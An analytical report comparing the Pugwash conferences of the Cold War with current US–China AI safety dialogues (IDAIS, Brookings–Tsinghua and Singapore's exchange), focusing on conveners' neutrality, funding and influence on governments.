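The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence, published a 139-page staff study, *Pugwash conferences* (1961). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the study's fifteen conclusions in a newsletter. Later historical work is relevant to several of them.

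| What the Senate staff alleged | What historians have found |
|---|---|
| The Soviet government approved the meetings, and an academy under Communist Party discipline chose the delegates | Correct. The party leadership approved the 1957 delegation of three scientists and a translator, who also reported to the KGB |
| The conferences served a Soviet plan to discredit American nuclear policy | Correct about Soviet intentions. Twelve pages of instructions for the second conference told delegates to mobilize scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests |
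| Eaton's money made the conferences possible | Mostly correct for the early years, though public money paid for much of the 1958 conference in Austria |
| The organizers kept the proceedings from the American public but sent them to Khrushchev | Misleading. They sent them to heads of state and government generally, and to all past participants |
| The American scientists did not understand how the Soviet academy was tied to the party | Wrong about the leaders, who knew of these ties and saw them as a possible route to the Kremlin |

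The staff were therefore right about much of what Moscow wanted, but they were wrong to treat the Western organizers as its dupes. They also counted Russell among those who set out to weaken American resistance to Soviet aggression, although a Soviet magazine had described him in 1955 as a self-declared anti-communist who happened to support Soviet positions on disarmament.

Lüscher found that Soviet leaders were quick to use the first conference's results. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the party should cite the scientists' movement in support of its own demands. By mid-August 1957, on the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement that praised the Pugwash meeting and backed Moscow's latest proposal, a halt to nuclear testing, with no inspections. The Western participants had not endorsed that proposal. Conveners that publish statements, including the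 IDAIS statements, can't control which governments will quote them.

Complaints from the Soviet side were milder. Khrushchev was unhappy that the Americans who made decisions did not attend. Topchiev twice asked the committee for a message of solidarity with Linus Pauling, an American chemist whom Senate investigators were pursuing, and his colleagues declined both times. He seems to have thought them too afraid of their own anti-communists, but he did not accuse the organizers of working for Washington.

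### What the organizers changed

The Americans wanted to be rid of Eaton, but his help was hard to replace. The committee held a 1959 conference in Baden, near Vienna, without his money, and Rotblat later blamed the conference's disappointing results on poor organization. Within weeks the scientists met at Eaton's lodge again.

The break with Eaton came in the autumn of 1960, after a news agency quoted him as announcing that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and the two other American committee members replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor had any say in their content, and that from then on he could come only as a guest. They explained that the conference would meet in Moscow because every earlier meeting had taken place in the West. In a statement that FAS printed, the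 committee added that it had refused even secretarial help from Eaton's office for the Moscow meeting.

Sachse found that the committee had already decided to replace Betty Royon, assistant to the American millionaire Eaton, as conference secretary. Her successor was to be Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet translator who worked for the KGB. The committee gave up the help of Eaton's office to look less pro-Soviet in America, and its reliance on a Soviet intelligence officer was less visible to the American press.

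Money came increasingly from national Pugwash groups, each of which paid the committee an annual sum. There were ten groups by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Some meetings also had local sponsors. According to Pugwash (1963), the organization's newsletter, the academies of Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Soviet bloc, sponsored that year's conference in Dubrovnik, which 13 Americans and 11 Soviet scientists attended. National groups also let each country deal with its own critics. When the committee could not agree on a new name for the conferences, it let each group choose, and the Americans dropped the word "Pugwash".

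Rabinowitch also wanted to change Pugwash's purpose. In a 1959 letter to Rotblat, he distinguished mobilizing scientists and public opinion from carrying messages between governments, which he preferred. He thought suspicions about Pugwash's respectability mattered a great deal for carrying messages but not for mobilizing opinion. He wanted strategists from RAND and NATO to attend, and thought the work between governments could do without famous campaigners such as Pauling. In 1960 the committee decided to hold only private meetings for the time being. Journalists could not attend, but participants and governments received the proceedings.

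IDAIS still tries to do both jobs. Rabinowitch would probably have told SAIF to publish less and invite more people defence ministries trust.

At the end of the 1950s, Pugwash also sent a questionnaire to 35,000 people to learn what scientists outside its guest lists wanted. The response rate was 83% in the Soviet Union but only 20% in Western countries. Most Western respondents favoured small conferences or study groups, while Soviet respondents overwhelmingly wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion. Since the Soviet academy ran its part of the survey and probably tallied the answers, the Soviet result may reflect official policy more than scientists' opinions. A similar survey by SAIF would face the same difficulty in China, but it could show how far the views of researchers elsewhere differ from the consensus statements.

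### Whether opinion followed

Governments became friendlier to Pugwash. British officials had regarded the conferences as communist fronts and were still undecided in 1959. They then asked John Cockcroft, a leading government adviser on atomic energy, to assemble a strong and politically reliable team for the Moscow conference. By 1962 the Foreign Office supported two conferences in England, but it was also trying to influence who went and what they said, so Pugwash had to protect its independence.

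The change was just as quick in Washington. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been to two Pugwash conferences before he became President Kennedy's science adviser, and other government advisers attended in the following years. Sachse thinks this was possible only because the organizers had accepted American conditions, including distance from Eaton. That may be so, but the letter about Eaton, Kennedy's election and the Moscow conference all fell within about three months, and an administration that included Wiesner might have taken Pugwash seriously even if Eaton had still been providing some of the funding.

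Congressional investigators remained suspicious after the break with Eaton. The Senate study, which appeared after it, still listed his money among the reasons for suspicion, though the investigators conceded that one complaint, about pressure for unanimity, might not apply to the Moscow meeting. Three years later the same staff returned to the subject of Soviet influence in the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). In November 1995, after Pugwash and Rotblat had won the Nobel Peace Prize, the conservative American group Eagle Forum was still attacking the conferences as propaganda. Its *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash* includes the charge that Eaton wanted them held abroad to escape the American press, which is odd because he employed his own press officers.

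So the reforms may have reassured officials who had a use for Pugwash, but they did little to persuade people who objected to the whole idea. SAIF could expect a similar result if it changed its donors.

Chinese scientists came to the early conferences, then stayed away for many years. Kraft and Sachse, summarizing research by the historian Gordon Barrett, link Chinese participation to Beijing's relations with Moscow and the split between the two communist powers. If that is the main reason they left, better treatment by the organizers would probably not have kept them coming. Chinese scientists could likewise stop attending IDAIS because of a dispute unrelated to SAIF.

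### What Pugwash achieved

According to Noema, Pugwash played a part in the partial test ban of 1963, the treaties on non-proliferation and missile defence, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Its documented contribution is smaller, though not trivial.

At the second conference, in 1958, the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a small group of American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home and proposed it to Khrushchev that June, together with the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme and the minister responsible for it. The party leadership approved it within the month. The meeting did not happen that year, but Lüscher says the idea returned in 1960 with more success. Szilard's conversations at the 1958 conference also helped the mother and sister of Edward Teller, the chief designer of the American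 hydrogen bomb, to leave communist Hungary.

The 1960 Moscow conference brought Wiesner together with Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts in the test-ban talks. Sachse believes such contacts helped keep the effort to stop testing alive through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Norman Cousins, an American who had no role in running the conferences, provided another unofficial channel, carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the ten months before the 1963 treaty. Ideas also passed from the official talks to Pugwash. Its newsletter described how speakers at the 1962 and 1963 conferences had discussed the course of the official disarmament negotiations (Pugwash, 1964).

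Later writers tend to give Pugwash more credit. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the scientists' private conversations as support for arms-control negotiations throughout the Cold War. That is plausible, but the piece does not identify a clause in any treaty that existed because of Pugwash. Some of the credit comes from insiders, among them Martin Kaplan, a former secretary general, who thought Pugwash had helped bring about the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Paul Rubinson, a historian of American science, however, concluded that scientists on both sides, some of them at Pugwash, helped make a complete test ban impossible.

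Kraft and Sachse explain why Pugwash's influence on governments is so hard to prove. The organizers did much of their business by telephone or in person and avoided writing down anything sensitive, and many government files remain secret. An informal remark may also have reached a minister through two or three other people without leaving a record. This discretion was part of what made the meetings useful to governments. SAIF may have the same trouble showing what IDAIS has achieved, since its published statements are not evidence that a government changed course.

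### How far the comparison with IDAIS holds

The biggest difference from AI is that hardly anyone doubted the danger of nuclear weapons. Scientists in the 1950s disagreed about a test ban, inspections and how much harm low doses of fallout did, but they all accepted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Rabinowitch could therefore ask for guests from RAND and NATO who opposed his politics but took the subject seriously. SAIF can do the same with American and Chinese defence experts who fear runaway AI, but not with researchers who doubt that there is a danger, and Pugwash offers no example of how to treat them.

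Eaton's case is likewise about countries. He agreed with the scientists about nuclear war, but his friendship with one of the two governments made him a liability. This supports the test that Guest and colleagues set for donors. The case doesn't show whether a donor's fear of AI matters, because the critics Sachse describes objected to Eaton's politics, not his fear of nuclear war.

Guest and colleagues also cite Pugwash as a precedent for meetings where one side's participants are closer to their government. Soviet scientists' government ties made them less free to speak but more useful to talk to. Topchiev followed instructions, but he could also get a proposal to Khrushchev, while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington. Xue Lan's post as an adviser to China's cabinet could have the same two effects. There is no public evidence that Chinese participants in IDAIS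 receive written instructions, but historians learned of the Soviet instructions from archives, so the current lack of evidence is a weak reason to think there are none.

Governments, not companies, owned the nuclear weapons discussed at Pugwash, so an adviser who convinced President Kennedy had convinced someone who could stop American tests. Private companies build most of the advanced AI systems in the United States, so a scientist who persuades an official has persuaded only someone who might regulate those companies. According to Noema, "disinterested scientists" are needed to counter the companies' ambitions. Many IDAIS participants fit that description, but others work for AI developers.

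Pugwash also gave the other side a share in running the conferences, which SAIF is not known to have done. Soviet members sat on the committee that chose the guests and venues. They insisted on inviting Eaton to Moscow, though the Americans would have preferred not to, and they kept the question of the name off the agenda there. If SAIF set up a committee with equal numbers of Chinese and American members, outsiders would no longer have to guess how much say the Chinese founders have. But the committee would also give Beijing, through the Chinese members, the kind of influence over the meetings that Moscow had when its own man became conference secretary.

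## Conveners with other purposes: Brookings–Tsinghua and Singapore

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a US–China dialogue on AI and national security as equal sponsors since 2019. Singapore's government has also gathered Chinese and Western AI scientists twice, in 2025 and 2026. None of these conveners has made loss of control its mission. If people doubt SAIF's fairness because of its mission, they should doubt these conveners less. No participant is known to have compared the three in public, so the evidence is indirect.

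### A dialogue with two sponsors

*How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar transcript, records the founders' differing accounts of how the dialogue began. Xiao Qian of CISS recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying after a session on AI at a peace forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, described a fear that two governments with little contact would slide into an arms race. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the meetings, traced the idea to a conversation he had with an unnamed senior leader.

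All three were worried before the first meeting. Xiao said both institutions felt that AI could threaten world peace, and Forrest called AI "way more dangerous than nuclear". So Brookings and CISS are no more neutral than SAIF, although their concern began with war between states and SAIF's with extreme risks from AI itself.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the Berggruen Institute as the other funder. The institute also co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. At the webinar, Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, introduced Forrest with a reminder that Brookings is independent. Forrest then used his welcoming remarks to campaign for a rule against harming civilians, and argued that AI could deter wars by putting the people who order them in danger. Forrest's public advocacy doesn't show that he influences the private meetings, but it does show that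 SAIF is not the only convener whose donors have a cause.

The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That is about two a year, the same pace as IDAIS, but sustained for nearly seven years, through a pandemic and changes of American president. Brookings says the teams meet in neutral countries. At least two rounds took place in Munich, though, and Guest and colleagues would probably have called Germany a third country rather than neutral ground, because it is an American ally.

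This dialogue began with the military uses of AI that Guest and colleagues advised organizers to avoid, including how weapons identify targets and how AI interacts with nuclear weapons. It continued nonetheless, and later rounds added cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

The way the teams handle such subjects may be part of the explanation. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs their war games, writes scenarios about accidents that could have happened to either country, so nobody can tell whose weapon has gone wrong. When the teams meet in person, Americans and Chinese play on the same side. The two delegations have also taken turns supplying scenarios, and Schneider said each learns what the other fears from the scenarios the other picks.

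Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole explained that a country has a reason to cut corners on safety if it believes its rival doesn't understand these failures, and the memos weakened that belief. Each side offered evidence about itself, so neither needed the third party who vouches in Kydd's model, though a memo by academics can't show what an army will do.

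### Definitions instead of a consensus

The dialogue's main public product is a pair of glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so neither side had to accept the other's wording. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), includes loss of control, so the subject reached this agenda too, even without a convener devoted to it. The glossary uses "existential risk" in an unusual sense, for any event that permanently harms a fifth of the world's population, or that makes half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. FAR.AI had human extinction in mind when it described the purpose of the Ditchley meeting, so an expert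 who attended both dialogues could hear the same phrase used for quite different disasters.

Dong Ting, who later criticized the struggle to define AI risk, worked on the terminology from September 2023. At the webinar, Dong praised this work for revealing where the two countries' views of risk diverge, and said that agreement on definitions was not the only aim. Ryan Hass of Brookings then said that the Chinese members seemed more doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking). Dong agreed that there was a gap, citing a Chinese tradition that sees intelligence as endless learning from experience and many Chinese companies' focus on practical applications.

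An IDAIS consensus statement could not include an exchange like that. Dong's praise comes closest to being evidence that a Chinese participant finds the Brookings format fairer, but it was praise for the method, which SAIF could adopt without changing its mission.

### Mutual interest and the two capitals

In July 2026 Hass and his colleague R. David Edelman discussed why the dialogue had lasted. Edelman said it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026). Both countries fear that AI could draw them into a war neither wants, and both fear its use by criminals and terrorists.

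Eighteen months earlier, Meserole had said the dialogue had a "really high trust environment", and Xiao had said the experts came to trust each other. Their accounts are compatible with Edelman's, which was about governments. The governments remained suspicious even as the participants got to know one another over dinners and side conversations.

If Edelman is right, a convener's impartiality matters less than it might seem, because an expert who believes the meeting serves his own country can tolerate a host he considers partial. That would apply to SAIF as much as to Brookings. But he and Hass were describing a success they had helped produce. Participants in dialogues that ended because nobody trusted the host are much less likely to discuss them on a podcast.

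The two sponsors are partial to their own countries. In April 2024 Brookings advised Washington to win allies over to "its vision" while it talked to Beijing. Xiao wrote in June 2026 that China had repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue and that Washington needed to change its mindset. Many of the definitions in the American glossary come from Pentagon documents. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, and Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister.

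Savun's idea of relative bias fits this arrangement well. Each sponsor is known to lean towards one side, and their biases roughly cancel out. A Chinese participant who thinks Brookings has slanted the agenda can complain to CISS, which has the standing to act. Outsiders don't know whether Andrew Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin could do the same for a Chinese guest of IDAIS.

Two partial sponsors can't correct a bias they share. Both treat AI as a national security matter and want to be useful to their governments, so neither has much reason to raise a subject that would embarrass Washington and Beijing equally. Edelman considers it an advantage that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. People who hope to advise ministers, or to hold office again, may avoid proposals that ministers would find absurd. Closeness to power hasn't stopped all such talk, though. Lu Chuanying, a CISS fellow,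 said at the webinar that countries should show restraint in developing military AI and using it on the battlefield.

Joint sponsorship also doesn't remove suspicion of either side. A Republican official could see the American delegation as representing the Democrats' future foreign policy, because Kahl served under President Biden and Hass helped run Xi's previous state visit, under President Obama. On the Chinese side, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a graduate's prize essay, reports that Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or a message from the state.

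Being close to government gives the sponsors a better chance that someone in office will listen. By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that people, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November, and Kahl said the participants were proud of it. The timing doesn't prove that the dialogue influenced the two leaders, and the same is true of the Geneva talks, which Concordia AI credited with the same result. Edelman makes a smaller claim for unofficial dialogues, saying they can't have more access than official ones but may produce better ideas.

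### Singapore as host

Guest and colleagues named Singapore as an example of neutral ground. Its government held the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and the second in May 2026. Each drew more than 100 people, the first from 11 countries and the second from 13. Each produced an edition of the Singapore Consensus, a survey of the research problems that participants consider most urgent.

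According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight drafted the first edition by combining Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report with existing research agendas, including some from AI companies. The committee sent the draft to all attendees and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep points of broad agreement. It left out policy research, so contributors did not have to endorse a law or a red line.

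The document names the committee and the people who coordinated the writing. SAIF could do the same for IDAIS statements, whatever its views on AI.

The second edition covers more ground than any IDAIS statement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) sort the research into seven areas of policy:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and sexual images made with AI
- mental health and consumer protection
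- the reliability of AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own
- models that anyone can download and modify
- loss of control, and the growing use of AI to supervise other AI

A researcher who cares mostly about present harms would find more to work on here than in the London statement, though bias and jobs still have no heading of their own. The first two areas are in the same order as the London participants' priorities a month earlier, which makes it slightly more likely that events, and not SAIF's tactics, put misuse first in London. This evidence would be stronger if the two groups had been independent of each other.

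The 2026 steering committee had 14 members, including all four founders of IDAIS (Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yao and Zhang). It also included Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Dawn Song, who have signed IDAIS statements; Brian Tse of Concordia AI; Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai laboratory co-hosted an IDAIS meeting; and Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The secretariat consisted of four people from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, two from Concordia AI and one from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of SAIF's main donors, contributed to the text.

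Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui of SAIF contributed to the first edition. SAIF later helped run a workshop on what the next edition should change, which the organizers announced in *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* (Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub). Someone who distrusts the people around IDAIS would find many of them involved in Singapore too.

The committee became more balanced between countries. In 2025, five of its eight members worked in North America and two in China. In 2026, six of its 14 members worked in North America, five in China and three in Singapore.

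AI companies are also better represented on these guest lists than on those of IDAIS. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic contributed in both years, and people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei joined them in 2026. Only one employee of an American company has signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. This difference is the best sign that another convener can attract people whom SAIF has not, but it is easy to explain in other ways. An employee risks less by commenting on a list of research topics than by signing a demand for compulsory registration of her employer's models, and companies have commercial reasons to accept a government's invitation. The breadth of the lists also doesn't prove that both governments accept Singapore as a host, since neither list shows anyone under the name of a US federal agency.

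### What the host wants

Singapore has its own interests in AI. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) told the scientists that her country wants to become a leading AI hub and that safety is a vital part of its "value proposition". This gives Singapore a reason to prefer research that makes AI trustworthy over arguments for building less of it.

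She listed four worries: loss of trust as fakes and scams spread, cyberattacks, disruption to jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies and countries. She also mentioned loss of control as a further security concern that experts were raising. The 2026 Consensus has no separate area for jobs or dependence, so Singapore doesn't seem to have dictated the contents, although the decision to cover only technical research would have limited coverage of both subjects anyway.

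Singapore has since taken positions on what governments should do. In September 2026 its foreign minister proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety and said it was too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A month later the prime minister suggested an international trial of incident reporting (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). These proposals commit the host to more specific policies than SAIF's mission statement does, but they don't favour China or the United States, which is probably what matters most to the two governments.

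Singapore may find it harder to keep an equal distance from China and the United States because, unlike a private charity, it may have to choose between their blocs. China has invited Singapore to join its new AI cooperation organization, and the United States leads a rival coalition called Pax Silica. In September 2026, Southeast Asian countries had no common position on either, and Singapore was still considering the invitation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

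### The three side by side

| | IDAIS | Brookings–Tsinghua | Singapore exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener's stated view | Extreme AI risks need global coordination | AI could cause a war that neither country wants | Safety builds the trust that AI adoption needs |
| Funding | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Packard Foundation | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Government host; any other contributions unknown |
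| Venue | Britain, Italy and China | Third countries, and online during the pandemic | Singapore |
| Who attends | Mainly senior computer scientists, with some policy experts | Security and technology experts, some of them former officials | Scientists, company staff, officials and non-profits |
| What it publishes | Consensus statements with signatures | Parallel glossaries, and reports by each side | A survey of research priorities with named contributors |
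| Known access to officials | Participants have presented statements to officials, including in Beijing | Members have served in government; effect on policy unproven | A minister opens the meeting; officials contribute to the text |

The table can't show whether SAIF's mission makes people trust it less, because the three cases differ in at least six ways and almost any explanation would fit. Brookings and CISS may have lasted longer because they share control, because they kept quiet for the first few years, or because avoiding war is an easier purpose to defend in both capitals. Company staff may go to Singapore because of the host, the subject or the kind of document they are asked to help with.

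People who have attended more than one of these meetings could compare the hosts. Xue has taken part in IDAIS and in Singapore, Dong in Singapore and in the Brookings dialogue, and Fu has signed an IDAIS statement while chairing the centre that co-sponsors the Brookings dialogue. None of them is known to have said publicly which host was fairer. Xiao, who helps run a competing dialogue, expressed no preference when she mentioned IDAIS in September 2026.

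A researcher could isolate the effect of the host's identity by sending Chinese and American scientists the same agenda and draft guest list, but randomly varying whether the named convener is SAIF, Brookings and CISS jointly, or Singapore's government. Each scientist would be asked whether they would attend and how fairly they expected to be treated. The answers would measure only the host's reputation, because scientists can't judge its conduct before the meeting.
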